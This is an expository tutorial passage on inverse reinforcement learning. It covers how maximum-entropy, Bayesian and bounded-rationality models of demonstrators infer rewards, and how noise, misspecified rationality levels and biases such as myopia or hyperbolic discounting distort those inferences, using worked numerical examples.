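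For the commuter with α = 10, the connecting route takes 46 minutes on average, but this formula treats it as taking 42.1. The commuter still takes the direct train on 70% of days, so the recovered dislike of changing trains rises from 19.4 points to 23.3 to compensate.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, correct this by counting only the randomness in each action, given what the demonstrator knows when choosing it. The commuter cannot use the train's arrival time to decide whether to board it. The quantity to maximise is the *causal entropy*,

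E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to the same feature constraints. Solving backwards from the last step gives the maximum causal entropy model, with α = 1 and a reward of ω · f(s, a). Its soft value takes the logarithm within each possible next state and only then averages over those states, so it gives no bonus for risk. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's own randomness, which would otherwise draw the policy towards unpredictable places. If every action has only one possible result, the two versions are the same.

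### What the fit means when the model is false

Now suppose a fallen branch blocks the middle of the cyclist's path. The cyclist passes it on the left, at 0 metres, half the time and on the right, at 2 metres, the other half, and never rides into it. The reward class still contains only the distance from the left edge.

The cyclist's average is 1 metre, the same as for someone who picks at random, so the recovered weight is 0. Interpreted as a goal, a weight of 0 means the cyclist is indifferent. The fitted policy rides into the branch a third of the time.

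Maximum likelihood chooses this policy because it is the closest one in the model family, in a particular sense. For any fitted policy,

average log-probability of the data = −(entropy of the data) − (KL divergence from the data to the policy)

The fit cannot change the first term, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence, as Stanford University lecture notes show for statistical models in general. For the cyclist, the divergence is

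½ ln(½ ÷ ⅓) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ⅓) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to something the demonstrator does, but penalises it less for doing things the demonstrator never does, so the best fit can include hitting the branch.

The table compares this cyclist with three others.

| Share of rides at 0, 1 and 2 metres | Average | Recovered weight | Fitted shares | KL divergence |
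|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 1 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.41 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |
| 60%, 0%, 40% | 0.8 | −0.30 | 44%, 32%, 24% | 0.40 |

The first three cyclists behave quite differently but have the same recovered reward. They also have the same average log-probability under the fitted policy, −1.10, because that number depends on the data only through the average distance. Comparing likelihoods would therefore not show that the model describes one of them perfectly and the others badly, so the observer has to compare the fitted choices with the actual ones.

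The matched average guarantees that the fitted policy earns as much as the demonstrator under any reward in the class, but not under other rewards. If the reward subtracts 100 points for hitting the branch, the cyclist loses nothing and the fitted policy loses an average of 33 points per ride.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove a different guarantee that holds even if the demonstrator does not follow their model. Their method has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions, measured by average log-probability, of any method given only the dynamics and the feature expectations. An observer who knows only that a cyclist's average position is 1 metre can do no better in the worst case than assign a probability of one third to each position. This is a good reason to use the fitted policy for prediction when so little is known, but it is not evidence that the cyclist is indifferent between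 the positions.

The general theory of such estimates comes from econometrics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) explains that maximum likelihood still converges under fairly general conditions when the model is false, a result he credits to earlier work by Berk and Huber. The limit is the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. White adds that this limit may or may not give the right value for a quantity of interest. In the cyclist example, it gives the right average position but the wrong goal.

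White also shows that the standard statistical tests are invalid when the model is wrong. With 100 rides, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.12 for the cyclist's estimated weight, but the actual standard error is 0.15. The fitted policy implies a variance of ⅔ in the cyclist's position, whereas the actual variance is 1, and this mismatch can be used to test the model. Such a test can detect a bad fit, but not a false reward that fits perfectly, such as the one for the commuter with mistaken beliefs about connections.

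### How a frequent mistake becomes a preference

The entropy bonus makes it possible, in Gleave and Toyer's words, to "model suboptimal demonstrator actions as random mistakes". In any single choice, the model gives a better action a higher probability than a worse one. It can therefore only represent a mistake that the demonstrator makes more often than the correct action as a preference.

The fourth cyclist in the table might be a British tourist in France who wants to pass the branch on the right but, out of habit, passes it on the left in 60% of rides. The recovered weight is −0.30, so the tourist appears to prefer the left. The reward class contains the true reward (one point per metre from the left edge), so the error comes entirely from the behavioural model.

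The fitted noisy policy earns 0.8 points per ride under the true reward, the same as the tourist. But a self-steering bicycle that optimised the recovered reward would always keep left and earn nothing. The guarantee of equal performance applies to the noisy policy, not to a policy that optimises the recovered reward.

Optimising the recovered reward sometimes improves on the demonstrator. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. The optimal controller for the cost function their method recovered did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. Maximum margin planning produced a controller that performed poorly, because no cost function made the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

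They attribute this to the quadratic cost. With a quadratic cost and linear dynamics, the fitted policy is an optimal controller plus random noise. The noise makes the helicopter stray further and use more control effort, so removing it lowers both the true and the recovered cost. The demonstrator's mistakes were also random disturbances around the correct action, much like the noise in the model.

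### What a penalty on the weights does

Feature averages from a small sample are unreliable, so an observer may not want to match them exactly. Suppose the fitted average for each feature i only has to be within δᵢ of the demonstrator's. The same derivation then leads to maximising

ω · μ_D − log Z(ω) − Σ δᵢ |ωᵢ|

The tolerance for each feature becomes a penalty on the size of its weight. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's proof of this, in which the penalty is stronger for features whose averages are less certain. A penalty on the squared weights is similar, but the mismatch it allows grows in proportion to the weight.

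The first kind of penalty sets a feature's weight to zero whenever the data are within the tolerance of what a demonstrator with no preference for that feature would produce. If the tolerance is 0.1 metres and random riding averages 1 metre, a cyclist who averages 1.08 metres gets a weight of zero.

The tolerance matters even more for a demonstrator who never varies. No finite weight reproduces the behaviour of a cyclist who always rides at 2 metres, because the fitted policy gives other positions some probability. The fitted weight is 2.4 with a tolerance of 0.1 metres and 4.6 with a tolerance of 0.01 metres. The cyclist behaves the same way in both cases, so the apparent strength of the preference depends on the tolerance the observer chooses.

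### Prediction on familiar roads and new ones

A reward can be wrong about the goal and still predict behavior well. By Pinsker's inequality, the fitted probability of any event is off by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence over whole trajectories is 0.02, no predicted probability for the demonstrator's behavior in that environment is off by more than 10 percentage points. The fitted policy also matches the demonstrator's average total for each feature, apart from sampling error and any tolerance the observer allows.

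Ziebart and colleagues tested their model's predictions on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips. They then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its starting point and destination.

| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
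|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant. The trips had many different destinations, so the weights must have captured something that carries over between journeys. But both sets of trips used the same road network, and much of the accuracy didn't require learning any preferences, since simply predicting the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance.

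Changes to the environment can expose errors that did not matter before. Suppose roadworks close the right side of the cyclist's path. The cyclist who avoids the branch will now always pass it on the left, but with the recovered weight of 0, the model predicts a collision on half of all rides. The algorithm chose that weight to match the averages with all three positions open, so they may no longer match when one is closed.

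### The same problem in economics

Economists' dynamic discrete choice models give the same choice probabilities as the maximum causal entropy model, so they face the same difficulties. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) warn that using the wrong parametric reward model (a fixed formula with a few adjustable numbers) can bias the estimated rewards and invalidate conclusions about *counterfactuals*, such as what people would do if some options were no longer available. The cyclist's reward model, with its single weight on distance, is an example, and it gets the roadworks counterfactual wrong.

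They let the reward be any function of state and action instead of fixing a formula for it. They start from the log-probability reward, which differs from the true reward only by potential shaping if the demonstrator follows the entropy model. It therefore gives the correct difference in return between any two policies in the original environment, even though it does not reveal the true reward. They also derive confidence intervals for these differences that remain valid when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the choice probabilities.

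Suppose the first cyclist hits the branch on 1% of rides and otherwise passes it equally often on each side. The log-probability reward makes hitting the branch 3.9 points worse than passing it on either side, so this flexible reward captures what the single weight missed. For the tourist, however, it still represents the habit as a preference, making the left 0.4 points better than the right.

Predictions for a new environment also require a *normalisation*, an extra assumption that selects one of the many rewards that fit. The economists' anchor action is one example. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise it by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. Rawat and Rust describe Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serialised fiction, in which the anchor action is leaving the story and its reward is assumed to be zero.

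A small example shows how much such an assumption can matter. A reader decides whether to start a two-part story and, after the first part, whether to read the second. Reading either part is worth 0, as is never starting, but stopping halfway is frustrating and worth −2. Under the entropy model with α = 1 and no discounting, the reader starts the story 53% of the time and continues to the second part in 88% of those cases.

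An analyst who assumes that stopping is always worth 0 can reproduce both figures exactly by assigning a reward of −2 to the first part and 2 to the second. If the publisher then dropped the second part, the story would end after the first and nobody would have to stop halfway. The reader would start it 50% of the time, but the analyst would predict 12%.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a reward together with a separate potential shaping term, which is meant to absorb whatever depends on the dynamics of the training environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. The robot learned to crawl using the separated reward, while a policy trained by a related method without the separation failed completely. The proof that the separation works assumes that actions have predictable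 results and that the true reward depends only on the state. The commuter's dislike of changing trains would violate the second assumption if changing is an action.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some important counterfactuals don't depend on the normalisation, because every reward that fits leads to the same answer. For example, if the publisher kept both parts and offered a bonus worth one point for starting, the true reward and the analyst's would both predict that the reader starts 76% of the time.

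## Demonstrators who choose noisily or plan only so far

The exponential formula fits both someone whose hand sometimes slips and someone who makes the best choice available when thinking takes effort. Theories of *bounded rationality* treat a suboptimal choice as a sensible one for a person with limited time, memory or attention. On this view, β measures how little effort thinking takes, and it may change with the stakes or the problem.

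### The price of departing from a habit

Suppose an office worker picks a lunch at the canteen every day. Without any thought, the worker would take the soup on 80% of days and the curry on 20%, which is the worker's *default policy*. The curry is in fact worth one point more. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, propose that people in this position maximise expected value minus a cost for departing from the default:

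Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

Here U(a) is the value of option a, p₀(a) is its probability under the default and p(a) is its probability after thinking. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how badly the default predicts the worker's actual choices, and 1/β is the price of each unit of it. As in the maximum entropy derivation, the best probabilities make every slope zero, with a multiplier ν for the condition that they add up to one:

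U(a) − (1/β)( log( p(a) / p₀(a) ) + 1 ) + ν = 0

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β U(a)) / Σ p₀(b) exp(β U(b))

If the default gives every option the same chance, this is the Boltzmann formula, and the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus. With the worker's default, the worker chooses the curry 40% of the time when β is 1 and 83% of the time when β is 3.

An observer who knows that β is 1 but ignores the default will see soup chosen on 60% of days and conclude that the soup is 0.39 points better. The default adds 1.39 points to the soup's apparent value, which reverses the inferred preference.

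The worker does not have to calculate any of this. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple search that produces the same probabilities. The search proposes options at random, with their default probabilities, and the worker accepts each proposal with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the value of the best option. When β is 1, the worker always accepts the curry when it is proposed but accepts the soup only 37% of the time, and considers two proposals on average before choosing. When β is 3, the average is about four. In a simulation with a million options, search effort grew roughly in proportion to β, but further effort improved the choice by less and less.

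*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) points out that planning cut short only looks to an outside observer as if it optimised this trade-off. According to *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019), policies at lower values of β can be read as earlier steps in the deliberation that leads to the policy at a higher value.

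A person might have a fixed limit on thinking instead of a penalty for it. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives both versions, which can produce the same behaviour in one problem and different behaviour in the next. Suppose the curry improves and is now worth two points more than the soup. If the penalty for thinking stays the same, with β at 1, the curry's share rises from 40% to 65%. If the worker has a fixed limit and was already using all of it, the share stays at 40%. An observer therefore cannot tell from the second worker's choices whether the curry is better by one point or by a hundred.

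### Paying for information

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay study a person who does not know what the options are worth and has to pay to find out. The cost is λ times the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by entropy. This is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask. When the options have values v₁, v₂ and so on, the best strategy picks option i with probability

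Pᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ Pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is the same formula, with 1/λ in place of β. Here the weight Pᵢ is how often the person picks option i on average over all the situations that might arise, so unlike a fixed habit, it depends on the person's beliefs and on the cost of information. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann one.

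A simplified version of their transport example shows how this differs from noise. A bus is worth 1 point if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. A train is always worth 0.5. With λ = 1, the traveller takes the bus on 62% of fast days and 38% of slow days. If the train is worth 0.65 instead, checking the bus's speed is no longer worth the effort, so the traveller always takes the train, even when the bus is fast and would be better by 0.35. A noisy traveller with β = 1 who knew the bus's speed would take it on 59% of fast days. An observer who assumes that the inattentive traveller knows the speed will conclude that even a fast bus is much worse than the train.

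Matějka and McKay also show that their model handles duplicate options sensibly. Suppose a bus and a train are equally good, and the company adds a second bus that differs only in colour. In the Boltzmann model, the train's share falls from a half to a third because there are now three options. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are otherwise the same ignores one of them, so the train's share stays at a half.

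A low β can therefore have several causes, and what would help the demonstrator depends on the cause.

| Why β is low | What would improve the person's choices |
|---|---|
| The person's hand slips | Better controls |
| Thinking is costly | More time, or a better default |
| Information is costly | Telling the person what the options are worth |
| The person responds to circumstances the observer cannot see | Nothing, because the choices are already optimal |

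### A probability for every reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir use the exponential formula to give every reward in the class a probability instead of choosing one. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour. The *likelihood* is the probability that a demonstrator with a given reward would take the observed actions. The observer multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward after seeing the behaviour.

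Suppose a second worker has no default, chooses with β = 1 and values the curry one point above the soup. The observer considers it equally likely that the curry is better by 1, that the two are equal, and that the curry is worse by 1. The worker has curry at three of the first four lunches. If the observer correctly assumes that β is 1, the posterior probabilities are 58%, 34% and 8%. After 40 lunches, 30 of them curry, the probability that the curry is better by 1 is over 99%.

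The prior can encode a belief that most states have a reward close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with one such prior, and an optimal demonstrator whose whole policy is known, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's linear programme returns. The penalty on reward size in that programme therefore acts as a prior.

An observer who must act can average the possible rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and find the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the highest expected return, because the return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. After four lunches, the curry's average advantage is 0.58 − 0.08, or 0.5 points, so serving curry is the best policy.

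The experiments used random environments with between 10 and 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a reinforcement learner stopped before it had finished learning, and the other planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. Neither demonstrator followed the exponential formula exactly, so the method can tolerate some error in its likelihood. But the test was mild, because the learner was close to optimal and the planner looked almost as far ahead as the task required.

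A false likelihood can also produce certainty about the wrong reward. Suppose the observer sees the same 40 lunches but assumes that β is 3. A worker with that β who valued the curry one point more would choose it 95% of the time, and an indifferent worker would choose it half the time. The observed share, 75%, is more probable under indifference, so the posterior probability of indifference is over 98%. Further lunches in the same proportion would make the observer more certain.

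Like maximum likelihood, the posterior concentrates on the reward whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the behaviour. Its spread measures the uncertainty left by limited data, assuming that the likelihood is right and the true reward is in the class, and does not include doubt about either assumption.

### Why the scale matters when demonstrators differ

The observer who assumed β = 3 went wrong partly because the three candidates fixed the size of the rewards. If one candidate had given the curry an advantage of one third of a point, it would have fitted well, and the observer would have correctly concluded that the curry was better.

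In the Boltzmann model, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward. Someone who picks one of two options 73% of the time might have β = 1 and value it 1 point more than the other, or have β = 10 and value it 0.1 points more. For a single demonstrator, this ambiguity is usually harmless because both interpretations rank policies the same way. It matters when the reward has to be weighed against something else. For example, an assistant that interrupts the worker only when the gain is at least half a point would interrupt under the first interpretation but not the second.

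The scale also matters when the observer combines data from several people. Suppose two workers have the same tastes, but the first has β = 1 and the second has β = 3. The first chooses the curry over the soup 73% of the time, so the curry is 1 point better than the soup. The second chooses a salad over the soup 73% of the time, so the salad is only 0.33 points better. An observer who assumes that both have the same β will conclude that the curry and the salad are equally good. An observer who thinks the first worker is more reliable will conclude that the salad is better than the curry. More data of the same kind would not correct either mistake.

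The observer could correct it by watching both workers choose between curry and soup. Suppose the first picks curry 73% of the time and the second 95%. The log odds are about 1 and 3, so if the workers have the same tastes, the second worker's β is three times the first's, and only the overall scale remains unknown. If their tastes might differ, the second worker could instead have the same β as the first and prefer curry to soup three times as strongly.

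### Measuring how reliable people are

One way to estimate β is to ask people to pursue a known reward, collect their responses and find the β that makes those responses most probable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt a robot. People may be much better at comparing two routes than at steering a robot along one, so β may differ between types of response.

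In simulated grids, a simulated person gave five responses for each of four known rewards, and these were used to fit β. An unknown reward was then learned from five more responses. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better policies than the common default of β = 1, and almost as good as those from the true β. Fitting also helped with some systematic biases, but not with over-optimism.

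Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if the curry is one point better than the soup and the worker has soup once, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward with β = 1, but about one in 22,000 with β = 10, so assuming the higher β makes one mistake almost enough to rule out the true reward.

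They therefore recommend erring toward a low β. Part of their argument is that the true reward has the highest likelihood under any assumed β if the person never makes mistakes, but this is not true in general. Suppose the curry is really 0.1 points better and the worker always takes it. With β = 1, a reward that makes the curry 1 point better gives those choices a higher probability than the true reward does. A low β protects against trusting mistakes too much, but it can still distort the inferred size of the differences between options.

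The value of β also affects which kind of response to ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative kind when the person was reliable, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories. Comparisons were more informative when the person was unreliable, even if β was the same for both kinds of response. A noisy person choosing among so many trajectories often picks one that reveals little about the reward, whereas in a comparison the observer can select two trajectories so that the choice between them reveals more.

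Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, using slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm chose which kind of response to request. Seven people are too few to establish the general size of these benefits, but the results agree with the simulations.

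The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own. If people have a fixed limit on thinking, it also assumes that both goals have the same stakes, because doubling every reward then halves the β that fits. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of good behaviour, as choices from a set of options. An observer who combines several kinds has to know how reliably people give each one, just as an observer who combines the work of several people has to know how skilled each one is.

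### Planning only part of the way

No value of β can describe someone who would choose well if the problem were easier to think through. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze with two stars. The agent normally prefers the orange star to the blue one, but in a second maze, where the route to the orange star is harder to find even though it isn't any longer, it goes to the blue star instead. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out, so the model predicts the same behaviour in both mazes. To an observer who has seen only the harder maze, the agent appears to prefer blue.

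Jacob and colleagues replace β with a *budget*, the number of steps an agent runs a planning algorithm before acting. They assume the algorithm can stop at any point and still give an answer. The observer estimates the reward together with the probability of each budget for each agent. Each planning step builds on the previous one, so computing predictions for all budgets up to 20 takes no longer than computing them for 20 alone.

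In their first test, simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps looked for the best of five exits from a maze. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted values of β did not differ significantly between agents and so did not reveal their differences in skill. But the agents followed the budget model exactly, so the test shows how well the method works when its assumptions are true. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to imperfect reward estimates.

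The advantage almost disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to identify, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%, when each model estimated a separate value for each level of player skill. With a separate value for each level of difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted about 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a model that varied a different setting of the same search algorithm. As one would expect, the estimated budgets were larger for stronger players and longer games. But the goal in chess is already known, so the chess test cannot show whether modelling the budget helps an observer discover what someone wants.

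Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan a little, act and then plan again. Their simulated agent searches through a limited number of future situations, 38 on average in the main experiments, and heads for the most promising one it finds. When it gets there, or when something unexpected happens, it makes a new plan. The observer keeps a collection of possible goals and partial plans, extends the plans as it sees new actions, and gives more weight to those that match the actions.

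This lets the observer recognise a goal even when the agent has made it impossible to reach. In one task, the agent had to unlock doors to collect one of three gems, and each key worked only once. The agent once used its first key on the nearest door to the blue gem, without realising that it needed the two other keys first. The method still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at several points in ten such sequences. The planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, people's judgements about its goal changed, and so did the planning model's inferences. The Boltzmann model's inferences did not, because it assigns a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own actions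 at random.

A method can agree with people and still be wrong about the goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of the actions. The test sequences were a mixture of optimal ones and ones generated by the planning model. One Boltzmann version calculated values for randomly sampled situations. The other was given the sequences in advance and concentrated on the situations that occurred in them, which would be impossible in live use.

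| Task | Possible goals | Planning model | Boltzmann, random situations | Boltzmann, advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting computer intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The planning model did much better than the first Boltzmann version mostly because that version could not finish calculating the values in the larger tasks. When the Boltzmann model was given the values in advance, it identified the goal by this stage more often than the planning model in all four tasks. The planning model was better early on in some tasks. After a quarter of the actions in the gem task, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann model given the values in advance.

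Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the planning model on the actions of five real people. It identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task, but the researchers did not report how a Boltzmann model did on the same data. In all these tests the observer chose from a short list of possible goals, which avoids the problem of scale but means the method does not learn how much the person values one outcome relative to another.

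### Using the reward in a new environment

A reward learned with the wrong β may still be useful elsewhere. Villin and colleagues analyse this case for their method of choosing environments for watching a demonstrator. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a different β from the one the observer assumes, it behaves exactly like a demonstrator with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. For example, if the true β is 1.2 and the observer assumes 1, every recovered reward is 20% too large.

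They prove that for small mismatches this adds an error of at most

(true β / assumed β − 1)² × a constant

where the constant depends on how strongly the reward affects behaviour in the available environments. The error does not shrink with more demonstrations. Doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% makes the bound four times as large. The result is purely theoretical, since the demonstrators in their experiments had exactly the β that the observer assumed.

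The error is less serious than it sounds, because Villin and colleagues score a policy by its expected reward plus the entropy bonus. Suppose again that the curry is one point better than the soup and the observer assumes β = 1. The fitted policy chooses the curry 73% of the time with the correct reward, and 77% of the time with a reward that is 20% too large. The second policy earns more of the true reward, but its score is about 0.004 lower because it is less random. If the observer drops the entropy bonus and optimises only the recovered reward, the change of scale does not affect which policy is best in any environment.

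The same bound covers a demonstrator whose objective differs slightly from the true one. In that case, dropping the entropy bonus does not remove the error, because the recovered reward may rank policies wrongly.

The analysis assumes the mismatch is the same in every environment. This may not be true if thinking takes effort, because a person will probably choose less reliably in a complicated maze than in a simple one. An observer who uses a single β for demonstrations from both mazes will then underestimate how much the person cares about differences that appeared only in the complicated maze. This is the same mistake as treating two workers of different skill as equally reliable, and it can change which policy looks best.

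## Demonstrators with systematic biases

Unlike noise, a bias produces errors in the same direction, so they do not average out. Suppose a demonstrator can take a reward of 1 now or wait three steps for a reward of 4. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the later reward is worth 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, so waiting is better. A demonstrator who uses this discount but chooses noisily, with β = 1, takes the 1 about 13% of the time. After many choices, the observer can infer the later reward from that percentage.

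Now suppose the demonstrator uses a discount of 0.5. The later reward of 4 is then worth only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the demonstrator always takes the immediate reward of 1. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 wrongly concludes that the later reward is below 1/0.9³, or about 1.4, whereas one who knows the true discount concludes only that it is below 1/0.5³, which is 8. Seeing the same choice more times would not correct the first observer's mistake.

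A better experiment would not correct the error either. An observer who varies the immediate reward would find that the demonstrator starts to wait once that reward falls below 0.5. From this threshold, the observer would infer a later reward of exactly 4 using the true discount, but about 0.69 using the assumed discount of 0.9. The second estimate is precise but too low by a factor of almost six.

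### Changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time

The *Bellman equation* defines the value V(s) of a state under optimal behaviour in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

P is the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all of them. A planner can start with a guess for every value and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) creates biased demonstrators by altering one part of this equation at a time. Replacing the maximum with an average that favours better actions gives the noisy demonstrator of the Boltzmann model. Changes to the other parts give systematic biases.

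Chan and colleagues model false beliefs about risk by changing the probabilities. For the *illusion of control*, they raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results to add up to one. When n is above 1, likely outcomes seem even more certain. For *optimism*, they multiply each probability by exp(ω(R + γV)), which makes good outcomes seem more likely when ω is positive and bad outcomes seem more likely when it is negative.

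They model *loss aversion* by changing the reward. A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size counts as −c log(1 + r), where c is the weight of losses relative to gains. The table shows how each bias changes the value of a gamble that wins 4 points with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 4.

| Demonstrator | What changes | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Nothing | 0.80 |
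| Illusion of control, n = 2 | The chance of winning seems to be 69% | 1.54 |
| Optimistic, ω = 0.1 | The chance of winning seems to be 77% | 2.16 |
| Loss-averse, c = 2 | Losses count double, on a logarithmic scale | −0.32 |

When a demonstrator will probably lose a gamble, optimism makes them overestimate the chance of winning, whereas an illusion of control makes them overestimate the chance of losing.

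Chan and colleagues note that their loss-averse demonstrator behaves exactly like an optimal one whose reward is the transformed reward. If the reward class contains the transformed reward, standard inference can fit the behaviour perfectly and recover the transformed reward instead of the original.

A bias can also change the plus sign in the equation. People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. In the extreme case, the value of a state becomes the larger of R and V(s′) instead of their sum. A demonstrator with this bias prefers a single reward of 5 to three rewards of 3, although the three add up to 9.

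*Myopia*, or short-sightedness, comes from changing how the equation treats the future. One version lowers γ, as in the opening example. Another applies the equation only h times, so the demonstrator ignores everything beyond h steps. With h = 3, it counts rewards at delays of zero, one and two steps, so it would take the 1 however large the reward after three steps was. An observer who knew this would learn nothing about the later reward from that choice, whereas the same choice by the demonstrator with a discount of 0.5 shows that the later reward is below 8. Calling either version a bias assumes that the demonstrator's real interests extend further ahead than its plans do.

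*Hyperbolic discounting* makes value fall steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Chan and colleagues replace the bracket in the equation with

(R + V(s′)) / (1 + k V(s′))

Under this rule, a reward of 1 that arrives after n steps is worth 1/(1 + kn). With k = 1, it is worth 1/2 after one step and 1/4 after three, whereas a constant discount of 0.5 per step would reduce it to 1/8 after three.

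Hyperbolic discounting is best known for making people's preferences reverse as rewards get closer. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Chan and colleagues' version has the hyperbolic curve but cannot produce this reversal, because each extra day of delay passes both values through the same increasing function, which preserves their order.

### Temptation and false beliefs

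*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who change their minds. The agent multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd) and recalculates the delays from the present each time it acts. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent takes $100 today instead. Thirty days before the same choice, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110.

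The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees these changes. A *naive* agent assumes it will stick to its plan, while a *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them.

Suppose k is 1 per step, a doughnut is worth 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 9.5. One doughnut shop is 4 steps away. The shortest route to the café takes 7 steps and passes a second doughnut shop after 5. Another route takes 8 steps and doesn't pass the second shop.

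At the start, the café is worth 9.5/8, or 1.19, and the nearer doughnut is worth 5/5, or 1. The naive agent therefore sets out for the café by the shortest route. After four steps, the second doughnut shop is one step away and worth 2.5, while the café is three steps away and worth 2.4, so the agent stops for a doughnut. The sophisticated agent predicts this and takes the longer route, by which the café is worth 9.5/9, or 1.06, still more than the nearer doughnut.

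An observer who assumes optimal planning cannot explain the naive agent's path with either preference, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. If the doughnut is worth 5, an observer who knows how these agents discount can infer from the naive agent's path that the café is worth between 8 and 10. The sophisticated agent's longer route narrows this to between 9 and 10. If the café were worth less than 9, the sophisticated agent would have settled for the nearer doughnut, and if it were worth more than 10, the agent could have walked past the second shop without giving in. An agent who was never tempted would have gone straight to the café, and the observer could have inferred only a lower limit on the café's value.

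False beliefs could also explain the agent's choice. Suppose there is also a closed noodle shop along the longer route. The agent may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the café. Evans and colleagues therefore assign a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting, foresight and noise, and update these probabilities as they observe the agent's actions.

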